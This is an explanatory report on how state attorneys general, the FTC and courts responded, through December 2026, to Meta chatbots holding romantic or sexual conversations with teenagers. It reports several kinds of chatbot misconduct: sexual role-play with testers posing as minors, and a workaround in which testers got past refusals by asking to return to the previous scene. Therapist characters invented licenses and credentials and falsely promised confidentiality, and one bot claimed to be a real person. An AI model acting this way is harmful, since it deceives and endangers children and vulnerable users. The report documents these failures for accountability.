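# State attorneys general and the FTC on Meta's AI chatbots and children

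## Meta's chatbots, its internal rules and the regulators' powers before August 2025

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has offered chatbots inside those apps since 2023. In mid-2025 anyone aged 13 or over could use them. On August 14, 2025, the news agency Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules let the chatbots hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Within weeks, Texas had opened an investigation and 44 attorneys general had signed a joint warning letter to AI companies. In the same period the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces federal consumer protection and competition law, ordered Meta and six other recipients to hand over information about companion chatbots, which simulate a friend, partner or confidant. A state attorney general is a state's chief legal officer, who can investigate and sue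 companies under the state's own consumer protection laws. Some of these officials had already written to Meta about the chatbots in the spring, after a newspaper tested them.

### What a teenager could reach

Meta's main chatbot was Meta AI, a general assistant like ChatGPT. Its minimum age was 13, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Meta AI*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator. The assistant was built into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, so teenagers with any of those apps already had it. Common Sense Media's *Meta AI*, a risk assessment by a US nonprofit that rates media for families, noted that the chatbots appeared among a user's real friends in Instagram's direct messages, and that parents could neither monitor nor block the conversations.

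Besides its assistant, Meta offered AI characters, which are chatbots with a persona. Meta made a few of these itself. It released 28 in the fall of 2023, many tied to celebrities, and deleted them less than a year later, but it kept a variant of one called "Big sis Billie", according to the Reuters articles collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Users made most of the others with Meta AI Studio, which Meta launched in the United States in July 2024 (Meta, 2024) and closed to new characters in August 2026. Users started from a template or from scratch, chose a name, personality, tone, picture and tagline, and then kept the character private, shared it with friends or made it public. Meta's launch examples included a chef's guide to local dining customs and a dog that offered affirmations. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk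 Sex With Users* (2025) reviewed characters that Meta recommended as "popular" and found that the vast majority would engage in sexual scenarios with adults.

It is unclear how many of these user-made characters teenagers could open. Employees told the Journal that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had agreed in late 2024 to bar accounts registered to teenagers from them. Yet in 2025 Common Sense Media, whose testers used teen accounts, still listed user-made characters among the things teenagers could talk to. *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that Meta restricted minors' access to personas such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl" after the Reuters report. If those were user-made, as the names suggest, the earlier bar either was not fully effective or covered only some user-made characters.

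### The Wall Street Journal's tests

The Journal began testing the chatbots in January 2025, after hearing from people familiar with the matter that Meta staff were worried about sexual role-play with minors. It held hundreds of conversations over several months and published its findings in late April. Some test accounts were registered on Instagram to 13-year-olds, and in some conversations the tester also opened by giving an age and a school grade. The assistant still engaged in sexual role-play.

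In one exchange the tester posed as a 14-year-old girl. Meta AI, speaking in the licensed voice of the wrestler and actor John Cena, promised to "cherish your innocence" and went on to a graphic sexual scenario. Another tester asked the same voice what would happen if a police officer walked in after an encounter with a 17-year-old fan. The bot narrated Cena's arrest for statutory rape and the end of his career. The Journal took this as a sign that the bots were aware the conduct was wrong and illegal. A narrower reading is still damaging to Meta, because the model could generate text that labelled the scene a crime and no safeguard ended the conversation.

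The assistant often resisted, refusing some prompts outright and steering others towards tamer scenes, such as building a snowman. Testers could regularly get past this by asking it to go back to the previous scene.

Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative, and a spokesman said the use was so manufactured that it was "not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The company has a point about frequency, since conversations designed to find failures cannot show how often ordinary users meet them, and the Journal gave no failure rate. Its suggestion that the failures took a lot of effort to produce is weaker, because one Meta employee had written in an internal note that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts", even for a user who claimed to be 13.

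Meta still changed the product. It created a version of Meta AI that would not go beyond kissing with accounts registered to teenagers, and it sharply limited explicit audio in the celebrity voices. But in the last days before publication, the Journal found that Meta AI still often allowed romantic scenarios even when users said they were underage. The restriction seems to have depended on the age given at registration. If so, it did little for a 13-year-old who had signed up as an adult.

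The Journal, citing people familiar with the decisions, also reported how the bots came to behave this way. At Defcon, a hacker conference, in 2023, contestants tried to make chatbots misbehave, and Meta's proved far less likely to do so than its rivals, and also more boring. Product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg was upset that the team was being too cautious. Meta loosened the limits, including by making an exception to its ban on explicit content for romantic role-play. Staff warned that this would give underage users access to bots that would engage in sexual fantasy. Meta denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

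Two documents followed the Journal's article within weeks, but neither changed much. On April 29, days after the story, the online safety group ConnectSafely revised its *Parent's guide to generative AI* (2025), which Meta carries on its site for parents. The guide covers scams, schoolwork and made-up answers, but not companionship or role-play. On May 27, the South Carolina Attorney General's Office (2025) sent Meta a letter from the attorneys general's offices of 28 states, including Texas. The offices asked six questions, including whether Meta had removed guardrails to allow sexual or romantic role-play and whether users under 18 could still access it. They requested answers by June 10, though a letter of this kind cannot legally compel a response.

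### The internal chatbot standards

By August, Jeff Horwitz, who had written the Journal's article, had moved to Reuters and had seen the rules themselves. The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. Meta's staff and contractors used it to decide which chatbot replies were acceptable when they built and trained the company's generative AI products. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it. It included a caveat that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

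One provision made it acceptable "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Another allowed a bot to describe a child in terms that showed the child's attractiveness, with "your youthful form is a work of art" as the example. The standards forbade describing a child in terms that indicated sexual desirability, but in the wording that Reuters quoted, this applied only to children under 13, and Meta's minimum age for users was 13. The standards also barred definitive medical or legal advice phrased as "I recommend", but did not require information to be accurate. Reuters found no restriction on bots telling users that they were real people.

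Meta confirmed the document was authentic. After Reuters sent questions in early August, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and said those policies prohibited content that sexualizes children. He conceded that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta did not change other passages Reuters had flagged, including those that allowed romantic role-play with adults, and it declined to provide the revised document.

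Stone's explanation is possible, since a company can have a sound general policy and a long manual for contractors that contradicts it. But three departments and an ethicist had let the contradiction through, and the passages were still there in August, more than three months after the Journal's article and more than two after the letter from the 28 states. This reflects poorly on Meta's review, whether nobody checked the manual against the complaints or somebody did and left it alone.

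The standards cannot show what any chatbot said to a child. They record what Meta's trainers could accept, and a trained model may be stricter or looser than those rules. The Journal's conversations and Common Sense Media's tests, published on August 28, show real outputs, but in both cases adults were chatting with the bots. Common Sense Media's testers found sexual content much better filtered on teen accounts than before, though explicit role-play still sometimes got through, and characters told testers things like "I saw you in the hallway". The one real user whose chats Reuters described at length was also an adult. Thongbue Wongbandue, a cognitively impaired man of 76, died after a fall on his way to meet "Big sis Billie", a bot that had assured him it was real and given him an address.

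At least one child has probably had such a conversation. Senator Edward Markey, in a letter to Meta, cited a survey in which 72 percent of teenagers had used companion chatbots, though that figure covers every company's products. Meta's chat logs would be the direct evidence, but outsiders could get them only with Meta's cooperation or through a legal demand.

### The legal tests

There was no federal statute on chatbots and children, so regulators had to use general consumer law. Every state has a law against unfair or deceptive practices towards consumers, and the FTC Act is the federal version.

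The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a policy statement. A claim, omission or practice must be likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably. Where a company targets a particular group, such as children, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would react. The claim, omission or practice must also be material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct, and the FTC generally treats safety claims as material. The FTC need not show that anyone was actually deceived, and it does not accept that a routine disclaimer necessarily cures a misleading message. The point about disclaimers is relevant to Meta because its chats opened with a notice that AI generated the messages. In Wongbandue's chat, the bot's first few texts pushed the notice off the screen.

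The parents' guide shows how such a case might go. In it, ConnectSafely wrote that Meta AI was open to everyone and had "content standards" setting out what the model may and may not generate. This was literally true, but those standards permitted romance with children. The FTC judges the overall impression a claim gives, and a parent would probably take the sentence as reassurance. Because consumers never saw the internal chatbot standards, they would be evidence that a public claim was misleading, not the deceptive claim itself. A finding of deception would establish that Meta's product differed from what it told people, but would not prove that a chatbot had harmed a child's mental health.

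A practice can be unfair under the FTC Act even if the company made no false claim. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The lack of parental controls would help a regulator show that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury. Substantial injury is harder to show. A reporter posing as a 14-year-old suffers no injury, so test transcripts can only support an argument about what was likely to happen to real users.

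A regulator that wins on either ground can make a company change its conduct. According to the FTC's (2025) overview of its powers, the agency's own administrative proceedings can end in an order to stop, but for civil penalties it has to go to court after the company breaks that order. State remedies vary with each state's statute.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) is narrower. It restricts collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent, and an amended rule that took effect on June 23, 2025 also requires separate consent for sharing a child's data with third parties, according to PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures*. COPPA does not regulate what a chatbot says to a child. A chatbot could flirt with a 15-year-old without violating the law, and a violation would prove only that the company mishandled data.

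### Getting hold of the evidence

Before suing, the FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, which requires the recipient to hand over existing documents or physical objects, testify under oath, or answer questions in writing. State attorneys general have similar powers under their own laws. Regulators could ask Meta for drafts of the standards, the names of the people who approved them, and chat logs. A recipient can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel its demand, and if the recipient refuses to comply, the agency must go to a federal court to enforce it. Regulators use these demands to find out whether there is a case, so receiving one doesn't prove guilt. The FTC needs "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law before it can bring a case.

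A 6(b) order, named after a section of the FTC Act, is even further from an accusation. It requires a company to file written reports or answers about its business, conduct, practices and management, and the FTC can use it for broad studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. A company that ignores the order and still hasn't complied thirty days after a notice of default owes a penalty for each further day. The FTC may publish parts of what it learns when that serves the public interest, and may share confidential material with other enforcement agencies. But the answers are the company's own account of itself, and a study can end with a report and no finding that anyone broke the law.

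### The lawsuits already under way

On October 24, 2023, 33 states jointly sued Meta in federal court in California over Instagram, Facebook and young users. Eight more states and Washington, D.C., brought their own cases, according to Barbara Ortutay of the Associated Press. Wilson Sonsini's *Coalition of States Sues Meta for Alleged Harms to Children and Teens* (2023) summarizes the states' allegations that Meta built its business on maximizing young people's time on its platforms and designed features to induce compulsive use while falsely assuring the public that they were safe. The states also brought a COPPA claim over data from children under 13. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2023) alleged that Meta knew the features harmed young people's health, including their sleep, and did not disclose it. The federal case did not go to trial until August 2026, shortly before a proposed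 settlement. The complaint was about social media features and predated Meta AI Studio by nine months, but its central charge, that Meta reassured families about a product its own staff had warned it about, could apply to the chatbots with little change.

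## August and September 2025: the Texas investigation, the joint letter and the FTC's orders

Texas announced its investigation on August 18, 2025, four days after Reuters described Meta's internal chatbot standards. The 44 attorneys general sent their joint letter on August 25, and the FTC announced its orders on September 11. Only the letter was mainly about romantic conversations with children. Texas investigated chatbots presented as therapists, and the FTC asked about nearly every part of the companion chatbot business.

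### Texas and the therapist chatbots

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation into Meta AI Studio and Character.AI, a rival service from the startup Character Technologies where users also make and chat with characters. His office claimed in the press release announcing it, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children* (2025), that the platforms' chatbots impersonated licensed mental health professionals and made up qualifications. It also claimed that the chatbots promised confidentiality, while the companies' terms of service let them log conversations and use them for targeted advertising and developing algorithms. Paxton did not mention romantic role-play or the internal chatbot standards.

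Paxton also did not describe his evidence, but much of it was probably already public. In April, 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* had described therapist characters that gave out fake license numbers. In June, the Consumer Federation of America filed a complaint against both companies, which 22 other groups joined. According to the federation's *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Blatant Deception by AI Companies*, the complaint went to the FTC and to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every state. Paxton's claims follow that complaint closely.

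Paxton sent both companies civil investigative demands, which are compulsory, to find out whether they had broken Texas laws against fraudulent claims, misrepresentations about privacy and the concealment of important uses of data. His release did not list the questions in the demands. Texas had earlier opened an investigation into Instagram, Character.AI and 13 other companies under two state laws on minors' data, according to a separate Texas Attorney General release. One of those laws, the SCOPE Act, bars online services from sharing or selling a minor's identifying information without a parent's permission.

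In response, Meta spokesperson Ryan Daniels, quoted in TechCrunch's *Texas attorney general accuses Meta, Character.AI of misleading kids*, said that Meta clearly labels its AIs and adds a disclaimer that responses come from AI, not people. "These AIs aren't licensed professionals," he said, adding that Meta designs its models to direct users to qualified professionals when appropriate. His statement partly answers the claim about qualifications, but not the one about confidentiality.

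Nobody disputed that both companies logged conversations, but the claim about advertising was weaker against Meta than against Character.AI. TechCrunch found that Character.AI's privacy policy covered targeted advertising, although the company said its early work on ads had not used the content of chats. Meta's policy allowed it to collect prompts to improve its AI and to share information with third parties, such as search engines, for "more personalized outputs", but did not explicitly mention advertising. TechCrunch argued that this amounts to targeted advertising because Meta's business relies on ads. That is a reasonable suspicion, but it is an inference about Meta's business, not a term users had agreed to. The Consumer Federation of America read the terms more broadly and thought they permitted ad targeting.

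It is also unclear how many children Meta's therapist characters reached. 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* reported that test accounts with under-18 birthdates got an error message when they tried to open AI Studio after the Wall Street Journal's article. But TechCrunch wrote in August that nothing stopped children from using therapy personas made by other people. These reports could both be true if Meta had blocked the page for making and finding characters but left other ways to reach them. Meta's records could settle the question, and Texas could request them through its civil investigative demands.

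### Applying the deception test to a therapist character

In an exchange that illustrates a possible case, a 404 Media reporter told an AI Studio therapist character on Instagram that she was severely depressed and asked whether it was licensed. It falsely claimed to be a licensed psychologist and said everything they discussed was "completely confidential". When she asked for credentials, it invented a doctorate, a board certification, more than ten years of experience and a license number, and offered to help her check the number with the licensing boards.

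Texas would have to prove its case under its own statute, but the FTC's deception test raises much the same issues. The statement about the license was false, as Meta's reply to Texas confirms. It is harder to say whether it would mislead a reasonable consumer. An adult who saw a label saying that AI wrote the messages would probably doubt that the writer held a psychologist's license, but a depressed 14-year-old might not. If Meta aimed these characters at teenagers, the test would be how a reasonable teenager would react.

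The label does much less to correct the promise of confidentiality. A company can keep conversations with software private, so a user could know that the therapist was a program and still believe the promise. It is also easy to show that the promise was material, because people disclose more when they think a conversation is private. Texas's best claim against Meta may therefore have been about privacy, even though the fake licenses got more attention.

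Texas would also have to show that Meta, and not the user who made the character, was responsible for the claim, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post. Meta could argue that users write the characters and that it only hosts them. But users can contribute very little. In a test described by eWeek, a technology news site, the user typed only the word "Therapist" and Meta's tool produced a smiling middle-aged woman called "Mindful Maven". In another test, by the Consumer Federation of America, the false claim can only have come from Meta's model. The group instructed a character not to present itself as licensed, but according to 404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say*, the character still replied that it had a license in North Carolina,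 and gave a fake number when asked.

Meta would have a stronger defense where a user had written the credentials into the character. That was common on Character.AI, where a character described as a "licensed CBT therapist" had exchanged 46 million messages. The Meta characters in the complaint had vaguer descriptions, such as "therapist: I will help", which had 1.3 million messages. Meta's terms barred users from seeking professional advice from its AIs, but a user who ignores that rule is not the one who made the false statement. One therapy character alone had 2 million interactions, so Meta could hardly say that it had no way of noticing.

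By June, two months before Texas acted, Meta had scripted its characters to say they were not licensed when a user mentioned a "licensed therapist". 404 Media found that characters with no connection to therapy gave the same reply, so the script probably reacted to the phrase alone. The change reduced the deception that Texas could find. It also makes it harder for Meta to blame users for the deception, because the script showed that Meta could override what any character told people about its qualifications.

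### The joint letter

The National Association of Attorneys General (2025) sent the letter to the chief executives of AI companies on behalf of 44 attorneys general. Republicans Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and Alan Wilson of South Carolina led the effort with Democrats Kwame Raoul of Illinois and Jeff Jackson of North Carolina. The signatories represented 42 states, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands (MLex, 2025), though they are often described as 44 states. Alabama, Kansas, Maryland, Michigan, Montana, Oregon, Texas and Wisconsin did not sign. Texas's absence probably does not mean that it disagreed, since Paxton's office had joined the letter to Meta in May and had its own investigation by August.

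Official lists of the recipients differ. The letter has 13 addressees: Anthropic, Apple, Chai AI, Character Technologies, Google, Luka, Meta, Microsoft, Nomi AI, OpenAI, Perplexity AI, Replika and xAI. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) lists the same 13. Replika is a product of Luka, so the letter addressed 12 companies. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) lists 12 names because it omits Character Technologies, but it still counts Luka and Replika separately.

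Meta was the main example. The attorneys general wrote that, according to internal documents, the company had approved chatbots that would "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay" with children, some as young as eight. The quoted phrase seems to be a journalist's summary of the standards rather than their text, though its meaning is close to the lines Reuters quoted. The attorneys general said they were "uniformly revolted" and that the conduct appeared to break their states' criminal laws. They also mentioned a letter many of them had sent Meta in May about its celebrity chatbots. In a footnote, they set aside the parts of the Reuters report on false information and demeaning statements, and said many of them would address those later.

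The standards bothered Skrmetti more than a malfunction would have. An algorithm that goes astray can be fixed, he said in his press release, but here the people running a company had adopted guidelines that "affirmatively authorize grooming". The word "grooming" overstates the evidence, since the standards set out which replies were acceptable and nobody has shown that Meta meant to prepare children for abuse. His distinction is still a good one, because a written rule shows what the company was willing to accept, whereas a bad reply may only mean that a filter failed.

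The attorneys general said much less about other firms. They mentioned a lawsuit against Google over a sexualized chatbot that allegedly steered a teenager toward suicide, and another over a Character.AI chatbot that allegedly hinted a teenager should kill his parents. The first is probably the case of a Florida mother whose son died at 14. Ticong (2025), in *Meta, Character.AI Accused of Misleading Kids With AI Tools 'Disguised as Therapy'*, describes that chatbot as Character.AI's, not Google's. The letter gives Apple, Microsoft, Anthropic and the remaining recipients a general warning, with no specific complaint about any of them.

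Much of the letter compares AI to social media. The attorneys general argued that technology companies had ignored warnings and pushed their products on children, and that dangers the platforms knew about had harmed some children. They also blamed themselves, writing that government watchdogs "did not do their job fast enough". The admission was fair, since many of these offices did not sue Meta over Instagram and Facebook until 2023, when Instagram was 13 years old. They also predicted that AI's potential harms would "dwarf the impact of social media", but offered no evidence beyond the incidents already described.

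The attorneys general promised to use "every facet of our authority", told the companies that they had legal obligations to children as consumers, and ended their letter with "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." They argued that a machine's involvement does not excuse conduct that would be illegal for a person. This is hard to dispute morally, but a criminal case would be difficult because laws against soliciting minors usually depend on a person's intent. Prosecutors would have to connect a chatbot's messages to the intentions of someone at the company. The attorneys general did not name a criminal statute or explain how they would make that connection.

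The letter contained no orders, questions or deadline, whereas the May letter to Meta had contained six questions and a date for answers. The National Association of Attorneys General acknowledged in its press release that the letter proposed no specific enforcement action and called it a notification. The letter could still matter later, because a company that has received such a notice will find it harder to argue that it did not know about the danger. Meta did not immediately respond to a request for comment from 404 Media (2025).

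### The FTC's orders

On September 11, the FTC announced 6(b) orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta Platforms, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Fortune (2025) called them letters, but the companies had to answer them, unlike the attorneys general's letter. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) required each company to file a report, sworn to by an official, within 45 days of receiving the order. Within 14 days, each company had to tell the agency which questions it could not fully answer and who held the missing information. Federal law penalizes filing a false report.

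Meta owns Instagram, so the seven recipients belonged to six corporate groups. The FTC did not say why it addressed Instagram separately, but its instructions suggest that an order to Meta Platforms alone could have missed records that only Instagram held. The FTC told each company to answer from information it already had or could access, and not to look for more in subsidiaries that were separate corporations.

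The FTC defined companion products to include any generative AI program that simulates human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, advice or entertainment. That would probably include both Meta AI, the general assistant, and the AI characters. Most of the FTC's questions covered the period since January 2022, and in many it asked for separate figures for children under 13, teenagers and young adults.

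The FTC asked each company for each product's monthly revenue and profit, and for any link the company had drawn between revenue and the time people spent chatting. It also asked what the company had done to make conversations longer or more frequent. It requested the 100 most popular characters in each age group and the instructions behind the top 25. It asked how companies chose which characters to offer and what they told users about characters presented as licensed professionals, which were the subject of the Texas investigation.

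On the problem Reuters had exposed, the FTC required companies to explain how they decided whether to allow sexually themed conversations, including with minors, and how those decisions affected the chatbots' replies. Companies also had to give statistics on how common sexually themed replies were in each age group. The press reports lacked this evidence, since only Meta could measure how often real teenagers received such replies. The FTC also requested all rules, standards and guidelines on chatbot content, and its definition of a document included drafts and earlier versions. Meta would have had great difficulty arguing that its internal chatbot standards fell outside this request.

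On testing, the FTC asked companies what they had checked before and after release, which safety measures they had considered and rejected, and why. Companies also had to give the job titles of the people who approved each release and hand over documents about concerns that employees or contractors had raised. Meta's documents could include the staff warnings about romantic role-play that the Journal had reported.

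The FTC asked how companies checked users' ages and what happened when a user's messages suggested that the user was a minor. These questions concerned the weakness the Journal had found in Meta's safeguards. Companies also had to describe what data they collected from conversations, what they inferred from it, how long they kept it and who received it. The FTC said it was interested in what companies did to comply with COPPA, so answers about data from users under 13 could reveal a privacy violation.

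The FTC's order did not accuse Meta of any violation. The published version is a form with a blank for the company's name, and Snap had to answer the same questions as Meta, although the Reuters story did not involve Snap's chatbot. The agency also promised to report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form, so even a damaging answer might never be published under Meta's name.

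The commissioners approved the orders 3–0. Chairman Andrew Ferguson presented the study as a way to protect children while keeping the United States ahead in AI. *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) was more pointed, citing reports that employees might have warned their companies about weak protections for young users. Holyoak had called for such a study in speeches in April and June, so the Reuters article cannot have been the only reason for it.

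The third commissioner used the strongest language about Meta. In *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, Meador (2025) quoted the standards' provision on "romantic or sensual" conversations and named Meta as its source. But he opened with ChatGPT and the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, and he agreed that the study had no specific law enforcement purpose. He wrote that if the facts warranted it, the FTC should follow up with targeted investigations, then act on any violation they uncovered.

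By the end of September, none of the three actions had produced a finding against the company.

| Action | Target | Legal basis | Compulsory force | What it had established about Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas investigation | Meta AI Studio and Character.AI | Texas consumer protection laws | Yes, through civil investigative demands | No violation; Meta confirmed that its AIs were not licensed professionals |
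| Joint letter | 12 AI companies, counting Replika as part of Luka | State consumer and criminal laws in general, with no statute named | None | Nothing new; the claims about Meta came from press reports |
| FTC orders | Seven companies, including Meta and Instagram | Section 6(b) of the FTC Act | Yes, with a sworn report due in 45 days | Nothing yet; the answers could show how often minors received sexual replies |

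## What Meta changed and what regulators did next, to December 2026

Two weeks after the Reuters report, Meta began to restrict what its chatbots would discuss with teenagers, and in January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters. New Mexico won a court order against romantic chatbot conversations with minors in August 2026, but Meta's settlement with most of the other states later that month was about social media.

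### Meta's changes for teenagers

In late August 2025, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, and to avoid potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with them. It also limited teenagers to a selection of AI characters. Meta described these as interim measures.

In October, Meta announced parental controls that it planned to release early in 2026. Parents would be able to block one-on-one chats with all AI characters or with particular ones, and to see what topics their children had discussed. They would not be able to turn off the Meta AI assistant. In January 2026, before the controls were ready, Meta said that within weeks teenagers would lose access to AI characters in all its apps until it had finished a new version. The suspension would apply to anyone who had given a teenager's birthday, and to users who said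 they were adults but whom Meta's age-prediction software classified as teenagers. Meta gave no date for the characters' return.

The suspension went much further than retraining, because teenagers could no longer talk to the characters at all. But it did not cover the assistant, which the Journal had used for its John Cena conversations. Teenagers who talked to the assistant still depended on Meta's training and filters for protection. Common Sense Media's tests on teen accounts cannot show whether Meta's changes worked, because the group published them just as Meta was making the first changes.

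Age prediction should catch some of the children who sign up as adults, a gap the Journal had found. It probably works better for older teenagers than for younger ones. In the *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, Judge Bryan Biedscheid wrote that users near 18 leave enough traces online for Meta to estimate their age easily, but users near 13 usually do not. He added that COPPA, the federal law on children's data, limits the data Meta could use to improve its predictions. Biedscheid adopted Meta's proposals on age checks but called them "far from ideal or sufficient".

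### A second joint letter

In December 2025, attorneys general from across the country wrote to Google, Meta, OpenAI and other AI companies, warning that their chatbots might be breaking state laws. Bonifield's *State AGs warn Google, Meta, and OpenAI*, in The Verge, reports that they called AI "a danger to the public". This time they were concerned about the danger to children and vulnerable people from what the Illinois Attorney General calls "sycophantic and delusional outputs", meaning replies that flatter users or encourage false beliefs.

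The attorneys general were also more specific in December than in August, when they told companies to "err on the side of child safety, always" in a letter published by the National Association of Attorneys General. In their December letter, they asked for safeguards such as independent audits and procedures for reporting harmful outputs, and they set a deadline of January 16, 2026, for a response. Neither letter was legally binding.

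### New Mexico's court order

New Mexico had sued Meta in December 2023, seven months before AI Studio launched, over child sexual exploitation on its platforms and the company's public statements about safety. The chatbots became part of the case later. In January 2026, shortly before the trial, Reuters reported on internal messages in the state's court filings. In one, from early 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy objected to letting adults create romantic characters who were under 18. In another, from March 2024, an employee wrote that staff had pushed for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, and that the leaders of the generative AI team had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg. Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively, and another message did suggest that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers.

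The message about parental controls is a second-hand account of what Zuckerberg decided, so it is weaker evidence than a message from him would be. But it fits the timeline, since Meta did not announce such a control until October 2025, 19 months later. It conflicts with Meta's earlier denial that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

In the first of the trial's two phases, in February and March 2026, a jury in Santa Fe heard the claims under the state's consumer protection law. It found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would not have used it if they had known. The verdict was therefore about Meta's failure to inform young users, and the jury did not say how much of it,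 if any, was about chatbots.

In May, Biedscheid heard the second phase without a jury. The state argued that Meta had created a public nuisance, which in New Mexico law is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public. Meta compared itself to a polluting factory, which a court can order to stop its emissions but not to close. Biedscheid accepted the comparison but ruled against Meta, treating psychological harm to children and their sexual exploitation as the pollution. On August 6, he ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund for treatment, screening and education. That brought the total to $942 million, according to the New Mexico Legislature's briefing *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026).

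In a short finding on chatbots, Biedscheid wrote that harmful engagement on Meta's platforms extends to users who interact with its chatbots in a sexualized way. He relied on one witness, Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, and did not estimate how many children in New Mexico had had such conversations. He was more forceful about Meta's defense, in which the company spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get around its safety tools, yet showed "exasperated surprise" that people did not use the chatbots as intended. Biedscheid thought it reasonable to expect that some users would misuse them, maliciously or mischievously. This is a good answer to Meta's complaint in 2025 that the Journal's tests were hypothetical, because a company that knows teenagers will try to get around its safety tools has to plan for it.

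He ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualized interactions between its chatbots and users under 18 in New Mexico. Meta must also stop adults in the state from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor. The word "discuss" could be a problem because, read literally, it would cover an adult survivor of abuse who tells a chatbot what happened.

It is also unclear whether the order covers Meta AI on WhatsApp. The paragraph on chatbots refers to Meta's chatbots in general, but elsewhere in the judgment Biedscheid wrote that his orders apply to Facebook and Instagram and not to WhatsApp, because it does not recommend content or strangers to teenagers. That reasoning fits social media better than chatbots, since a chatbot can flirt with a teenager on WhatsApp without recommending anyone.

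Checking compliance will be hard. Biedscheid refused the state's request for a child safety monitor, calling the proposed standards vague. Instead, Meta has to file its own progress reports every June and December, and the state can go back to court if it thinks Meta has fallen short. The obligations last five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. PBS noted that Meta has no deadline for introducing the new measures. Meta said it would appeal, which New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Source NM could take "months, if not years".

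### The consent judgment of August 2026

Torrez called the ruling "a blueprint" for other states, in a report carried by KSL NewsRadio. Less than three weeks later, on August 26, Meta settled with the attorneys general of 47 states, Washington, D.C., and three territories. The group did not include New Mexico, Texas or Florida. The trial in Oakland, California, was in its second week, and the four states whose claims the court was hearing wanted roughly $200 billion in penalties, according to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026).

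Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the settlement as a consent judgment the same day, so the court can enforce it as its own order. The Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas* reports that Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion and at most $17.1 billion. Fortune's higher figure of $18 billion seems to include Texas's separate settlement. Meta will owe part of the money, about $5.3 billion by Calvert's estimate, only if Google and TikTok adopt similar time limits, night blocks and age checks and each pay about as much themselves. Meta denied the allegations and any liability, and the states cannot use the deal as an admission in other cases.

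The main limits apply to users under 18 on Instagram and Facebook. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day and a default block from midnight to 6 a.m., and parents can lift both. Meta also has to block notifications by default at night and during school hours, offer teenagers a feed without algorithmic personalization, and respond to 90 percent of their reports of harmful content within six hours. An independent auditor, for which New Mexico has no equivalent, will have broad access to information and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general.

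| | New Mexico judgment | Consent judgment with 51 attorneys general |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Romantic chatbot conversations with minors | Banned | No specific ban |
| Time limit for users under 18 | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day, unless a parent lifts the limit |
| Checks on compliance | Meta's own reports, twice a year | Independent auditor for five years |
| Length | Five years, paused during an appeal if Meta posts a bond | Up to ten years; five for the two-hour limit |
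| Payment | $942 million | $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion |
| Liability | Jury and judge found Meta liable | Meta denies liability |

Torrez immediately noticed that the settlement lacked a chatbot ban. In Gioino's *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (2026), he said he had hoped a national settlement would include "a direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors". Neither California's summary of the terms nor the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026) mentions chatbots. In the Colorado announcement, Phil Weiser said the states had won relief "well beyond what any court has ordered". That was true of the daily limit, which works out at about 60 hours a month, but the New Mexico court had already ordered more on chatbots than the settlement did.

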